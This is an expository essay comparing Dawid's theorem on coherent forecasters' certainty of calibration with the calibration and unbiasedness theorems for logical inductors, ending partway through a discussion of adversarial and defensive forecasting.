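# Calibration and self-trust in logical inductors, compared with Dawid's theorem

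## Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, the events to which she gives a probability near $p$ occur with a frequency near $p$. For example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she announces a 30 percent chance of rain. Coherence depends only on the forecasts themselves, which must obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets the forecaster finds fair is sure to lose. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated, and he thought this counted against coherence.

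*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the standard of calibration to a different sort of reasoner, an algorithm called a "logical inductor" that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The paper proves that a logical inductor is calibrated in certain senses and that it comes to trust its own future beliefs. How much these results matter depends partly on how much calibration matters in Dawid's simpler case of weather forecasting.

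### The forecaster and her bets

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid imagines a forecaster who gives a probability each day that it will rain the next day. She gets feedback, meaning that before each forecast she knows whether it rained on all the days she has already forecast.

Dawid follows Bruno de Finetti in treating a forecaster's probabilities as betting prices. If she gives rain a probability $q$, she regards as fair a bet that returns $c(A-q)$, where $A$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and $c$ is a stake, positive or negative, that the other party may choose. If she gave 60 percent to rain and 60 percent to no rain, she would pay 1.20 for two tickets, one paying 1 if it rains and the other paying 1 if it does not, and lose 0.20 whatever the weather. Coherence means that no combination of bets she regards as fair guarantees her a loss, and the ordinary laws of probability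 follow from this requirement. A coherent forecaster therefore has, at least implicitly, a single distribution $\Pi$ over all possible weather histories. Her forecast for tomorrow is the probability $\Pi$ gives to rain, conditional on everything she has seen up to today.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. Someone who announced the local long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated but of little use. Many writers nevertheless considered calibration a minimum requirement, and Dawid cites work by Murphy and Winkler in which experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

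Before Dawid, John Pratt gave the core of the theorem for forecasts of medians, in an unpublished 1962 seminar paper at Harvard. Suppose a forecaster names each day a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum in Denver is as likely to exceed as not. She then gives probability 1/2 to an "over", a maximum above that temperature, whatever has happened before. So she gives probability $2^{-n}$ to every pattern of overs and unders across $n$ days, and must regard them as tosses of a fair coin. Now suppose that 80 of the first 100 temperatures are overs. She gave 80 or more overs a probability of less than one in a billion, but she will still give probability 1/2 to an over the next day.

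The forecaster is certain of being calibrated because she gets feedback. Someone who writes down medians for the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR, and sees no answers until the end, can coherently suspect that all her guesses are biased in the same direction. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the relevant theorems. A coherent assessor with feedback always expects to be calibrated, but without feedback she expects this on an exchangeable set of events (one whose order makes no difference to her) only if she judges the events independent.

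### The theorem and its proof

Dawid's result covers any sequence of forecasts with feedback and a very wide range of tests. Write $Y_i = 1$ if it rains on day $i$ and $Y_i = 0$ if it does not, and let $f_i$ be the forecast for that day, made the day before. A selection rule picks the days to test, using only what the forecaster knows before each outcome. Set $\xi_i = 1$ if the rule picks day $i$ and $\xi_i = 0$ otherwise. After $k$ days there are three quantities to look at:

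$$\nu_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\xi_i,\qquad p_k=\frac{1}{\nu_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\xi_i Y_i,\qquad \bar f_k=\frac{1}{\nu_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\xi_i f_i .$$

Here $\nu_k$ is the number of selected days, $p_k$ is the share of them with rain, and $\bar f_k$ is the average forecast on them. The theorem is that for any selection rule, with probability one according to $\Pi$, if $\nu_k\to\infty$ then $p_k-\bar f_k\to 0$.

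In ordinary calibration, the rule picks the days whose forecast lies within, say, one percentage point of 30 percent. The rule could also pick Sundays, or days that follow three wet ones. The only restriction is that it may not depend on the outcome $Y_i$ itself, since a rule that picked only dry days would force $p_k$ to zero.

The proof divides her error $Y_i-f_i$ on each selected day by the number of selected days so far, which gives $X_i=\xi_i(Y_i-f_i)/\nu_i$. The day before, she knows $\xi_i$, $\nu_i$ and $f_i$ but not $Y_i$, and her forecast $f_i$ is her expectation of $Y_i$. So under her own probabilities, each $X_i$ has expectation zero given the past, and the running total $U_k=X_1+\dots+X_k$ is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value.

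A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4. The factors $(\xi_i/\nu_i)^2$ on successive selected days are $1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, \ldots$, which add up to at most $\pi^2/6$. Because $U_k$ is a martingale, its increments are uncorrelated, so its expected square is at most a quarter of that sum, $\pi^2/24$ or about 0.41. This bound holds for every $k$, so by the martingale convergence theorem $U_k$ converges to a finite limit with probability one.

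The last step is Kronecker's lemma, a fact about ordinary series that involves no probability. If $\sum x_i/b_i$ converges while the $b_i$ increase to infinity, then $(x_1+\dots+x_k)/b_k$ tends to zero. When $x_i=\xi_i(Y_i-f_i)$ and $b_i=\nu_i$, this ratio equals $p_k-\bar f_k$. The same argument shows that the gap shrinks faster than $\nu_k^{-\alpha}$ for every $\alpha$ below 1/2, which is nearly as fast as the share of heads approaches 1/2 for a fair coin.

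The proof does not assume that days are independent or that rain has a "true" chance. It also does not involve the actual weather, since the expectations in it and the "probability one" in its conclusion are all taken under the forecaster's own distribution. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), a paper on idealised sequence prediction, distinguishes Dawid's kind of guarantee, calibration almost surely under the predictor's own distribution, from calibration on every sequence.

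### Rain every other day

One of Dawid's own examples shows how far apart the two guarantees can be. His forecaster believes that rain falls independently each day with some fixed but unknown chance, and starts out regarding all values of that chance as equally likely. After $n$ days, $r$ of them wet, her forecast is the rule of succession:

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}.$$

Suppose rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain. Her forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, and so on, converging to 1/2. She passes the plain test because eventually every forecast is close to 1/2, and it rains on half of the days with such forecasts.

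We can select only the days that follow a wet day, a test that Dawid himself recommends for this forecaster. The rule is legitimate because she knows today's weather when she forecasts tomorrow's. It never rains on the selected days, so the frequency of rain is 0, while her average forecast tends to 1/2. The gap between them therefore tends to 1/2, even though the theorem implies that it tends to 0 with probability one. Her forecast of rain is even slightly higher for dry days (just above 1/2) than for wet days (exactly 1/2).

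She cannot learn that wet and dry days alternate, because her distribution ignores order. Over ten days she gives every arrangement of five wet and five dry days the same probability, 1 in 2,772, including perfect alternation. She also gives probability zero to the whole class of infinite sequences in which the long-run frequency of rain after rain differs from the overall frequency of rain. This matters more than her giving probability zero to the alternating sequence, since she does that for every individual infinite sequence. Plenty of real weather might belong to that class, including any in which wet days tend to cluster.

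A forecaster with a broader prior, one that gave some weight to the possibility that each day's weather depends on earlier days, would soon detect the alternation. But the theorem also applies to her, so she would be just as certain of passing every test, including those her prior has not equipped her to pass.

### Dawid's conclusion and the replies to it

Dawid accepted that some logically possible events deserve probability zero, such as a dart hitting one exactly specified point on the board. But he held that miscalibration is different, because it happens to forecasters all the time and no sensible person rules it out in her own case. He appealed to a version of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that a forecaster should give positive probability to every event she cannot reasonably ignore. Coherence in the betting sense allows her to break this rule, and the theorem shows that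 if she gets feedback, coherence requires her to break it. This led Dawid to write that "my confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken".

Dawid argues that a forecaster who gets feedback as she goes cannot coherently recalibrate her forecasts. If it has rained on only 20 percent of the days to which she gave 30 percent, she could read her next "30" as 20, but she would then hold two probabilities for one event. Had she made all her forecasts in advance, 30 percent could be her opinion before seeing her record and 20 percent her opinion after. With feedback, she had already seen her record when she arrived at 30, so the 30 is already conditional on it. Dawid concludes, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." A forecaster who passes the plain test after recalibrating may also still fail on the days after rain.

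Dawid himself advised forecasters to treat their distributions like a computer program for medical diagnosis, using them while they work and changing or dropping them when their record goes bad. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will do better. A distribution that was calibrated whatever the outcomes would have resolved the conflict. Dawid doubted that one existed but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) then proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that there is none.

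In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but rejected the lesson Dawid drew from it. He argued that coherence is a very mild constraint, because it requires a person's beliefs to fit together but not to fit the world. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, though Kadane expected that something she had given probability zero would soon happen. If the weather did follow that pattern, she would pass every test and the apparently reasonable rule-of-succession forecaster would fail. In Denver, she would be proved wrong within the week. Coherence does not favour either forecaster, so it is not surprising that it does not guarantee calibration in fact.

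Kadane also asked what finite run of weather should persuade a forecaster that she is miscalibrated, given that no finite record constrains a limit. The objection is logically correct, and Dawid (2004) later conceded in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* that a definitive test will typically need infinitely many observations. The objection weakens his practical advice less, because that advice concerns long finite records to which the forecaster gave a probability near zero. Such a record, like Pratt's 80 overs in 100, looks alarming without any appeal to a limit.

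Kadane's remaining argument seems to me­an awkward one for both sides.

To write $\Pi$ down in full, a forecaster would have to anticipate every future observation and every new meteorological theory, and state beforehand how each would change her forecasts. Kadane called this beyond human capability. If she managed it, she would already have decided how to respond to a bad record, and would have no reason to change her mind when one arrived. Real forecasters have only parts of a $\Pi$, so they can revise their forecasts without contradicting a plan they had already made, but the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

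By 2004 Dawid had found a use for the theorem in testing probability models. He proposed to count a model as falsified if an event that the tester named in advance, and to which the model gives probability one, fails to occur. The theorem provides many such events, because the model gives probability one to passing the calibration test for each computable selection rule. There are only countably many of these rules, and countably many exceptions of probability zero together have probability zero, so the model also gives probability one to passing all the tests together. The forecaster's certainty of being calibrated had been an embarrassment, but on this view it makes her opinions open to refutation.

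Lad, in *The calibration question* (1984), argued that a limiting frequency is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event. He redefined good calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion, and showed that every coherent body of opinion has it. Under this definition, a forecaster with a run of bad results has to weigh the chance that she was unlucky against the chance that she knew too little. The drawback is that calibration no longer distinguishes between coherent forecasters, so Kadane's dogmatist is as well calibrated as any other.

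Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, raised the opposite worry, that the certainty is itself unreasonable. He proved that for every forecasting system, the sequences on which it is calibrated, even in a very weak sense, form a "meagre" set, which topologists count as negligible. If rationality requires coherence, it would then require a forecaster to be certain of succeeding at a task where failure is typical. The strength of this objection depends on whether one should expect what is typical in the topological sense. The sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads converges to one half are also meagre, yet few people would stop expecting a fair coin to produce one. Belot's result does show that whether miscalibration is negligible depends on how size is measured, and the forecaster measures it by her own $\Pi$.

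### Uncertainty about mathematics

In all these disputes, the forecaster is uncertain only about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts already known. In their example, someone knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. This may be because the input came from a coin toss they didn't see, which is uncertainty about the world. The uncertainty is logical if the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd and they haven't done the calculation. Thinking longer can remove logical uncertainty without any new observation.

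The laws of probability don't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as she is of the sum. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950, and in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the requirement until someone has proved the implication, but this doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then.

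A bet at a price of 10 percent on a claim about a digit guarantees one side a loss, because the digit is already mathematically determined. A coherent reasoner must therefore give each such claim probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Dawid's theorem holds trivially for her, because her forecasts always match the outcomes and there are no errors for the martingale argument to average out. The theorem does not apply to a reasoner who cannot compute the distant digits and gives a 7 a probability of 10 percent at each place, because each of those forecasts is incoherent. She is still calibrated on those digits by the ordinary test if about a tenth of them are sevens, as is the case among the digits computed so far.

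## In what sense a logical inductor is calibrated

A reasoner who gives each distant digit of pi a 10 percent chance of being a 7 is incoherent by de Finetti's standard, though it is hard to name a better probability. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues observe in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that a bookie can beat her by knowing a single logical fact that she doesn't. Logical induction still judges a reasoner by bets, but the bettors must be efficient algorithms, and they beat her only if their winnings grow without limit.

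### The logical induction criterion

We can treat each mathematical sentence as a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the reasoner posts a price $\mathbb P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\varphi$. This price is her probability for $\varphi$, and she must buy or sell shares at that price.

A deductive process gives the logical inductor a finite list $D_n$ of proved statements, which grows with $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.

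A trader is a betting strategy. On day $n$, it produces, in time polynomial in $n$, a formula for how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The formula may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but it must be continuous in them, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order. Without this restriction, there might be no prices at which the market could settle.

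Many of the trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. To value them, consider every assignment of true and false that is consistent, by propositional logic, with $D_n$. Each such "world" $\mathbb W$ gives the trader's holdings a value. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Big\{\mathbb W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ \mathbb W\text{ consistent with }D_n\Big\}$$

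has a lower bound but no upper bound, where $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day $t$, the trader has risked at most $t/2$ dollars, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose the axioms prove "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but settle neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$. Ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once the deductive process lists "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world.

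A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, meaning that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The criterion is compatible with the 10 percent price on a digit of pi. A trader with the true digit written into its program can win 90 cents on that sentence, but exploitation requires unbounded profit.

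### Three theorems about bias

The calibration theorems compare the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ with that sentence's truth value. Calibration would be too easy to achieve with later prices, since the price of any sentence that the axioms prove or disprove converges to 1 or 0.

Let $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. The sentences must be quick to write down, but proving or refuting them may take far longer. Let $\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi)$ be 1 if the axioms prove $\varphi$ and 0 if they refute it.

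Ordinary calibration sorts forecasts into bins with sharp edges, but for logical inductors the edges have to be soft. For a width $\delta>0$, let $\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(a<x<b)$ be 0 when $x$ lies outside the interval from $a$ to $b$, 1 when $x$ is inside it and more than $\delta$ from both endpoints, and linear in between.

**Recurring Calibration.** Let $a$ and $b$ be rational numbers and $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$ an efficiently computable sequence of positive rationals, and write $c_i=\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_i}(a<\mathbb P_i(\varphi_i)<b)$. Suppose $\sum_i c_i=\infty$. If the sequence

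$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}c_i\,\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n}c_i}$$

converges, its limit lies in $[a,b]$. If it diverges, it has a limit point in $[a,b]$, a value to which it returns arbitrarily closely, infinitely often.

So if the inductor prices infinitely many sentences near 80 percent, and the fraction of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to a value near 80 percent.

**Recurring Unbiasedness.** Let $w_1,w_2,\dots$ be a weighting, that is, numbers from 0 to 1 with infinite sum, and suppose an efficient program can produce, for each $n$, a continuous formula that gives $w_n$ from the prices up to day $n$. Then the running bias

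$$B_n=\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\big(\mathbb P_i(\varphi_i)-\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)\big)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}$$

always has 0 among its limit points, so 0 is the only value to which it can converge.

The weights determine how much each sentence counts in the test. Using the soft bin $c_i$ as the weight recovers Recurring Calibration, but the weights could also pick out the even-numbered sentences, or those whose price has just risen. In any such test, the bias cannot stay a fixed margin above zero forever, or a fixed margin below it.

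**Unbiasedness From Feedback.** Let $w$ be a weighting of the same kind, and let $f$ be a strictly increasing function with $f(n)>n$ and $f(n)$ computable in time polynomial in $f(n)$. Suppose that $w$ gives weight only to sentences numbered $f(1),f(2),\dots$, and that a machine can compute $\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_{f(n)})$ in time of order $f(n+1)$. Then $B_n\to 0$.

In this case, the tested sentences are far enough apart that a machine can determine whether each one is true before the inductor has to price the next. The conclusion is then stronger, giving a limit rather than only a limit point.

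### How a trader profits from a lasting bias

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related theorem, Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies, by constructing the trader explicitly. Their example uses the digit of pi at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, where Ack is the Ackermann function. In the usual version of this function, $\mathrm{Ack}(3,3)$ is 61 and $\mathrm{Ack}(4,4)$ is far too large to write out, but the sentence about that digit stays short. The digit needs to be distant because a trader can compute the $n$th digit in time polynomial in $n$, so the price of "The $n$th digit of pi is a 7" would soon follow the truth.

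Call a sequence of sentences $(\varphi_n)$ pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if the frequency of truth tends to $p$ under every weighting that Recurring Unbiasedness allows. The theorem is that $\mathbb P_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to $p$ for every such sequence. Suppose the sentences "this digit is a 7" are pseudorandom with frequency 10 percent, but their price drops below 6 cents infinitely often. A trader can then proceed as follows.

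1. It buys nothing while the price is 8 cents or more. Below 8 cents it buys more as the price falls, up to its full allowance at 6 cents.
2. Its allowance is one share, minus whatever it already holds in sentences that are still unsettled. It therefore never has more than one share at risk.
3. Every sentence gets settled eventually, which frees the allowance, and the price keeps dropping below 6 cents. Its total purchases therefore grow without limit.

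The amounts it buys, $T_1,T_2,\dots$, are numbers from 0 to 1 with infinite sum, and they depend continuously on the prices, so they are themselves an allowed weighting. By assumption, sevens have frequency 10 percent under this weighting too. Eventually the average payoff is at least 9 cents a share, while the trader never pays more than 8. Allowing 1 dollar for the unsettled share, its holdings are worth at least

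$$-1+0.01\sum_{i\le n}T_i$$

in every remaining world, and this grows without limit. The trader exploits the market, which is impossible for a logical inductor. A trader who sells rules out a price that stays too high in the same way. That the digits are unpredictable is a premise of the theorem. If some efficient rule did predict them, a trader could use it, and the prices would come to reflect it.

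Recurring Unbiasedness does not assume pseudorandomness, so the trader has to work with blocks of sentences. Each new sentence moves the running bias $B_n$ by less and less, so if zero is not a limit point, $B_n$ must eventually stay on one side of it, say below $-\varepsilon$. The shares are then underpriced on average. A trader can buy a block of sentences long enough to outweigh everything before it, in amounts small enough that the block costs at most a dollar. The block is sure to make a profit. The trader waits until all of it has settled, then starts another. This works only because the bias has the same sign at the end of every long block.

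### Clusters

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the bias keeps changing sign. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in cluster $k$ makes the same claim, that the digit of pi at position $\mathrm{Ack}(k,k)$ is even, so the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false. The table shows what happens if the first five clusters come out true, false, true, true, false.

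| Cluster | Sentences in it | Outcome | Sentences so far | True so far | Running frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 11 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 111 | 101 | 91.0% |
| 4 | 1,000 | true | 1,111 | 1,101 | 99.1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 11,111 | 1,101 | 9.9% |

Each cluster makes up slightly more than nine tenths of all the sentences up to its end. A true cluster therefore leaves the running frequency of true sentences above 90 percent, and a false one leaves it below 10 percent. A reasoner who assigns every sentence a probability of 50 percent looks calibrated at sentence 2,202, where exactly half of the sentences so far are true, and badly calibrated by sentence 11,111. As long as true and false clusters both keep appearing, her bias crosses zero again and again, so zero is a limit point of the bias, but the bias has no limit.

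Her price is right nonetheless. If the parities of these digits are hard to predict, a more general version of the pseudorandomness theorem shows that a logical inductor's price for the $n$th sentence tends to 50 percent. That version uses only weightings that put a bounded amount of weight on new sentences while an earlier one is still unsettled. The 11,111 sentences contain only five independent facts, so we can learn little about the reasoner from a frequency that counts them as 11,111. A trader can't profit from the swings either, because buying up a cluster is one large bet on one digit.

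If a weather forecaster knew that rain came in clusters like these, she could predict the rest of each cluster after seeing its first day. But a logical inductor can recognise that the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false without knowing which. These sentences are far from independent, so Kadane and Lichtenstein's condition for expecting calibration without feedback fails.

Logical relations are a poor substitute for feedback. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) studies predictors that answer logically related questions, and concludes that without the true answers one can show that a predictor is miscalibrated but never that it is calibrated. Prices of 70 percent for both a cluster's sentence and its negation must be wrong, but prices of 70 and 30 percent are consistent, and only the digit itself can provide evidence against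 them.

Unbiasedness From Feedback applies to the clusters if the test is sparse enough. For example, after a sentence from cluster 4, the next tested sentence must come late enough for a machine to have computed the digit at position $\mathrm{Ack}(4,4)$ in the meantime. On such a sparse sample, the bias tends to zero.

### Dawid's conditions and the inductor's

Dawid's theorem holds with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution. The theorems about logical inductors don't involve probability, since $\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)$ records whether the axioms prove $\varphi_i$. For example, take the alternating pattern on which the rule-of-succession forecaster failed, and let the sentences be true for odd $n$ and false for even $n$, each with a proof that can't be found until long after day $n$. The false sentences have frequency of truth 0 under every weighting, so a trader like the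 one above can profit by selling them until their price goes to 0, and another can buy the true ones until their price goes to 1. A logical inductor therefore passes the test that the weather forecaster was certain of passing but failed.

A logical inductor can do this, even though Oakes proved that no prior is calibrated on every sequence, because it has to pass fewer tests. Dawid allows any selection rule, however hard to compute, that uses only what the forecaster knows beforehand. In mathematics that restriction would exclude almost nothing, because the axioms already determine every digit of pi. A rule with unlimited time could select exactly the days on which the digit is a 7, and on those days the price could be 10 percent while the frequency was 100 percent. Limiting the tests to polynomial time serves the same purpose as Dawid's ban on using tomorrow's weather to test rain forecasts.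 The tests must also be continuous, which Dawid's theorem does not require. This rules out tests with a sharp cutoff, such as "every day with a price below one half", for a reason that becomes clear when outcomes can depend on the forecast.

The remaining difference is that Dawid's forecaster learns each outcome before she makes the next forecast, while a logical inductor may learn whether $\varphi_n$ is true only after a delay too long to express in any ordinary notation. Unbiasedness From Feedback restores Dawid's condition and reaches his conclusion that the gap tends to zero, so it is the closest counterpart to his theorem. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* obtains the same kind of convergence on every sequence for its own idealised predictor, which forecasts a sequence from the part it has already seen.

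### When the guarantees take hold

All of these theorems are about the long run, and the criterion does not specify when the long run begins. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. One could also do this on each of the first billion days. Kadane's objection to Dawid, that no finite record constrains a limit, applies here too.

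No computable function can give, for every sentence $\varphi$ and every margin $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price of $\varphi$ stays above $1-\varepsilon$ if $\varphi$ is provable. Given such a function, one could search in parallel for a proof of $\varphi$ and for a margin $\varepsilon$ and a day after the one the function gives on which the price is at or below $1-\varepsilon$. If $\varphi$ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price tends to a limit below 1, so only the second succeeds. The two searches would therefore decide whether any sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do.

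That argument concerns the price of a single sentence, so averages such as $B_n$ might still have a computable rate in particular cases, though Garrabrant and colleagues give none. Rates are known for forecasters who see every outcome. According to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026), Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that such a forecaster can keep her total calibration error over $T$ rounds to the order of $T^{2/3}$, and Dagan and colleagues improved the exponent slightly in 2025. The error per round then falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$.

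Critics of logical induction have taken the objection further. The paper's algorithm admits traders from an infinite list, the $k$th one on day $k$. If someone cut the list off at some astronomically large number, the general theorems would no longer hold, but no price that anyone will ever see would change. The theorems therefore seem to give little reason to expect good prices at any date we could reach.

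Part of the answer is that a date is the wrong thing to ask for. There can be no day after which traders stop winning, because some trader always has the next hard fact written into its program. What one can bound is the total each trader ever wins. The algorithm sets prices so that its whole mixture of traders never gains more than 1 dollar. In that mixture, the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$, and all the others together can lose at most 2 dollars. So this trader can never win more than

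$$3\cdot 2^{\,k+b}\ \text{dollars}.$$

With a budget of 1 dollar, the tenth trader on the list can win at most 6,144 dollars. If it makes a cent a share, as in the example of the sevens, the market can sell it at most 614,400 underpriced shares before the mistake has to stop. This is a finite guarantee, but it doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. It also weakens very fast down the list, and for the fiftieth trader the limit is nearly 7 quadrillion dollars. Listing simple traders first would help with simple patterns, but then much of the practical value would come from the order of the list, which the criterion doesn't specify.

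Defenders also compare logical induction with Bayesian learning. How fast a Bayesian converges depends on how much prior probability she gave to the right hypothesis, and she cannot separate two hypotheses until their predictions differ. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem that Bayesians' opinions merge gives no rate either. The comparison is fair with respect to mistakes, since a trader's weight in the mixture acts like a hypothesis's prior probability. It is less reassuring about feedback, because a Bayesian weather forecaster learns of each mistake the next day, while a mistake about a digit of pi can go uncorrected for longer than anyone could wait.

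A recent result suggests that the missing rate comes from the subject itself. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no computable function both gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and is additive over sentences that provably exclude each other. If one existed, an algorithm could use it to go through the sentences one by one, always choosing a truth value that kept the joint probability of all its choices above zero. This would produce a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. The best that remains is a function computable in the limit, which means that an algorithm produces guesses that converge to the function's values, with no guarantee at any stage of how close they are.

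The limit of a logical inductor's prices is a function of this kind. The prices have no computable rate of convergence, and neither do the guesses of any other computable method with a coherent limit, since a computable rate would make the limit computable. Such limits do not reassure Mercier and colleagues. They argue that scientists trust large-sample statistics because the rates of convergence are known to be reasonable, and that without a rate "a miss here is as good as a mile". They would still like a computable function that in some sense learns logically. A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable, so by their theorem those prices must be incoherent. The calibration theorems are about these daily prices.

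## Calibration against an adversary, and how little it can require

The calibration theorems for logical inductors allow only tests that vary continuously with the price. The reason is already visible in Oakes's proof that no prior is calibrated on every sequence. Oakes imagines weather that depends on the forecast. Whenever the forecaster gives rain a probability $x$, it rains with chance $f(x)$, where

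$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x+\tfrac12 & \text{if } 0\le x\le \tfrac12,\\[2pt] 1-x & \text{if } \tfrac12<x\le 1.\end{cases}$$

When she forecasts 30 percent, the chance of rain is 80 percent, and when she forecasts 70 percent, it is 30 percent. Let $f(a)$ be the chance of rain when she forecasts $a$. On those days the weather behaves like repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads with chance $f(a)$, so the share of those days with rain tends to $f(a)$. Since $f(a)$ never equals $a$, she is miscalibrated at every forecast she keeps using.

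Any $f$ with this property must be discontinuous. If $f$ were continuous, $f(x)-x$ would be at least zero at $x=0$ and at most zero at $x=1$, so it would equal zero somewhere, and a forecaster who announced that value would be right. Oakes's $f$ drops from 1 to 1/2 just after $x=1/2$, so his adversary must be able to tell a forecast of exactly 50 percent from one slightly above it.

In a comment printed with Oakes's note, Dawid gave a version that involves no chance, in which it rains on every day with a forecast below 50 percent and on no other day. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and within it the average forecast misses the frequency of rain by at least 50 points. The argument also applies to a forecaster who never announces the same number twice.

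Each day, Dawid's adversary picks an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 1/2. Under her own distribution, the first $n$ days of this weather have probability at most $2^{-n}$, which is less than one in a billion after 30 days. She remains certain of being calibrated because she is certain that the weather will not follow this pattern forever.

### Hiding the forecast

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra 1998) lets the forecaster randomise. The adversary may know her method and her whole record, but he must choose the day's weather before she draws her forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that she can then bring forecasts and frequencies as close together as she likes, whatever weather he chooses.

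Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain such results with one idea, which is to make today's error tend to go in the opposite direction from past errors. Suppose a forecaster uses only multiples of 10 percent. So far, it has rained on 3 more of her 40 percent days than she forecast, and on 1 fewer of her 50 percent days. Today she can choose at random, forecasting 40 percent with probability 1/4 and 50 percent with probability 3/4. Rain would worsen the 40 percent record if she forecast 40 percent, and improve the 50 percent record if she forecast 50 percent. A dry day would do the reverse. She is three times as likely to forecast 50 percent, but the error in that record is a third of the size. If we measure each record by its squared error, the expected worsening of one almost equals the expected improvement of the other, whether or not it rains.

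Unless the record for some forecast is exactly balanced, she can always find two neighbouring forecasts like these. It can't rain less often than a forecast of 0 percent implies, or more often than a forecast of 100 percent implies, so the errors must change sign somewhere in between.

A finer grid makes the cancellation more exact, but it also divides the days among more forecasts, each with its own chance error. With $m$ grid points and $T$ days, *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* gives a total error of order $\sqrt{mT}+T/m$. The best choice, $m\approx T^{1/3}$, yields the classical rate of $T^{2/3}$. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. Ignoring constants, this lowers the error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500.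 According to Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, the best known lower bound has exponent 0.54389, or about 1,800 over a million days.

### Leaving nothing to bet on

The forecaster can also announce her forecasts openly, without randomising, if the tests are continuous. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), imagine a sceptic who bets against her. Each day he announces a continuous function $S$, where $S(p)$ is the stake he will put on rain if she forecasts $p$. A negative stake is a bet against rain. If the outcome is $y$, he gains $S(p)(y-p)$. She then chooses her forecast as follows:

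- If $S(p)=0$ for some $p$, she announces that $p$, and there is no bet.
- If $S$ is positive everywhere, she announces 1.
- If $S$ is negative everywhere, she announces 0.

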